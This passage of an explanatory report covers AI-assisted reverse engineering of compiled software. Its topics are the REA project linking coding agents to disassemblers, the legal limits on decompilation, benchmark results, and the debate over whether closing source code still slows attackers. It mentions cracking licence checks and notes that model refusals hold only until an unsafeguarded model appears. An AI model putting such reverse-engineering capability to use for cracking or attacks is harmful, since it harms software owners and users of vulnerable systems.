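People with legitimate reasons to read a binary also benefit from these savings. Malware authors withhold their source too, and Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, far more than people could analyse by hand. Hospitals, factories and governments run firmware that they can inspect only by reading the binary. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary of Basque and colleagues' study by EURECOM, one of the institutions behind it, adds digital forensics and checking critical systems to these uses. It also mentions an illegitimate use, cracking, which means bypassing licence checks and copy protection.

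Some owners have lost their source code. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes how the consultancy Thoughtworks used AI to work out the behavior of a client's old system when only compiled binaries were left. The consultants estimated the full project would take six months and up to 20 people. In an interview with InfoQ (2025), they said detailed specifications for one part had given the client the confidence to go ahead. The client then chose another supplier, so the experiment didn't show whether the method works on a whole system.

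AI reverse-engineering also helps with compatibility work. Willison (2026) quotes Rick Brewster, who wrote the image editor Paint.NET, on using Claude to work out the formulas behind the built-in effects of Direct2D, a Windows graphics library. Brewster was impressed, but had to supervise Claude closely because it managed memory badly and made some poor design decisions. Willison has also heard many anecdotes about people using agents to reverse-engineer and automate devices in their homes.

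### Reverse Engineer Anything

The open-source project Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) packages AI-assisted reverse engineering for people who aren't specialists. It connects coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the disassemblers Ghidra, IDA and Hopper. By October 2026 it had over 200,000 stars on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). Stars are a kind of bookmark, so they measure interest better than use.

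*Reverse Engineering for Your Coding Agent*, the REA project's website, includes an example explaining why Windows Calculator gives 220 for 200 + 10%. The assembly sends multiplication and division down one branch. The other branch, which handles addition, multiplies the two inputs and divides by 100, so 10% means 10% of 200, or 20. The example clearly shows how an agent can derive a plain rule from instructions. It is weaker evidence that an agent needs the instructions, because Microsoft has published Calculator's source code and a model may know the rule from training.

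Botmonster Tech's *Reverse Engineer Anything lets your AI agent read any app* (2026) reports that REA rebuilt a function from a 1996 game that matches the original byte for byte. But on a simple app, an ordinary agent using only screenshots did almost as well as REA. Watching what a program does may be enough to answer many ordinary questions about it.

Smith (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Take Software Apart. DevOps Teams Need a Plan*, sees opportunities to replace old systems but raises concerns about intellectual property. Whether a use of REA is legal depends on the country, the licence and the purpose. Many commercial licences forbid reverse engineering. European Union law still allows a lawful user to decompile the parts of a program needed to make other software work with it, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors. US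 courts have accepted some decompilation for compatibility as fair use, but they have also enforced licences that prohibit it. A separate US law restricts breaking technical protection, with exceptions that include compatibility and security testing.

These rules are hard to apply to agents. An agent that decompiles a whole program before it knows what it needs will find it hard to stay within an exception that covers only the necessary parts. Companies that rebuild a competitor's product have traditionally kept the people who read the original apart from those who write the replacement, to show that the new code isn't a copy. An agent that does both jobs removes that separation. Using two agents and passing only a written specification between them might restore it, but it is unclear whether courts would agree if both ran on the same model. A byte-for-byte match is the best evidence that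 a reconstruction is accurate, but it is also the hardest result to present as independent work.

### What still slows a reader

Commercial systems can have hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code, far more than SRE-Bench's programs, and costs may grow faster than size. In the test with three compressors, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost was 35 times as high for the large private program as for the small one, although the large program was at most about 20 times as long. Its harder algorithms probably explain part of the increase.

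If code runs only on a company's servers, outsiders never receive the binary, so they have nothing to decompile and no patch to compare. They can only send requests and observe the responses, as the agents in ProgramBench did with programs they weren't allowed to read.

Refusals by AI models also slow reverse engineering, but the AI company, not the software's owner, controls this protection, and it hinders honest analysts too. It will last only until a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra is available without such safeguards.

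Readers also have to verify a model's findings, and each false alarm takes time to dismiss. Schneier and Lie note that Anthropic didn't publish how often Claude Mythos Preview flagged correct code as vulnerable, and that other researchers have found models that detect nearly every real bug but also report plausible ones that don't exist.

Schneier and Lie also expected models to be weakest on software unlike their training data, such as medical firmware and bespoke banking systems, although they warned that an attacker with expertise in the field could compensate. In SRE-Bench, published later, unfamiliarity alone didn't stop GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed every task on six firmware binaries written privately for a chip that doesn't exist. However, six binaries is a small sample, and the tasks didn't include finding flaws in a real device.

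### Whether closing the source still buys time

Security consultants at TrustedSec think vendors can no longer rely on attackers failing to understand a product. TrustedSec's *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed* calls hard-to-inspect logic "temporary friction" and argues that AI can help attackers just by shortening the search for weak points, even if it doesn't reverse-engineer everything perfectly. Popular AI also considers releasing only binaries a weaker barrier than it used to be, and expects companies to depend more on online services, proprietary data and expertise.

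Others think the remaining protection is worth having. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its main code in April 2026 after five years as open source. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, says that now AI can scan code systematically, open source is like giving attackers the blueprints to a vault, but concedes that closing it is "not a perfect solution". A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, nim-nim (2026), in *Closed source also has similar problems*, says that reading binaries takes more than pointing an agent at a disassembler. The commenter adds that publicising a flaw in proprietary software carries more legal risk, so the published record may understate what AI can do with binaries. The protection company Quarkslab, in *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering*, says that a customer who had declared obfuscation finished was not right, but "not entirely wrong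 either".

Some of this disagreement comes from failing to distinguish software that runs on the vendor's servers from software that customers download. Cal.com runs its product on its own servers, so outsiders who lose access to the source have no binary to read instead. Closing the source therefore hides much more from them than it would for a downloaded program. How much it hides also depends on what is already public. Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, although Pumfleet says the company has rewritten the parts that handle logins and data.

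The same dispute reached the UK government when NHS England told staff to make all source repositories private by default from 11 May 2026 (Digital Health News, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). Eden objected that others had already copied the code. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, found no evidence that the closures had deprived attackers of any meaningful advantage.

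The Government Digital Service responded within days with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepts that published source can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and speed up analysis, perhaps more so with AI, but attributes most of the risk to the flaws themselves and to organisations' failure to fix them quickly. Its main recommendation, quoted in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (Willison, 2026), is to keep code open by default, because closing everything adds costs and reduces outside scrutiny. A software company that earns money from its code has other reasons to keep it closed, but the security calculation is similar, in that the time gained is useful only if the company uses it to find and fix flaws.
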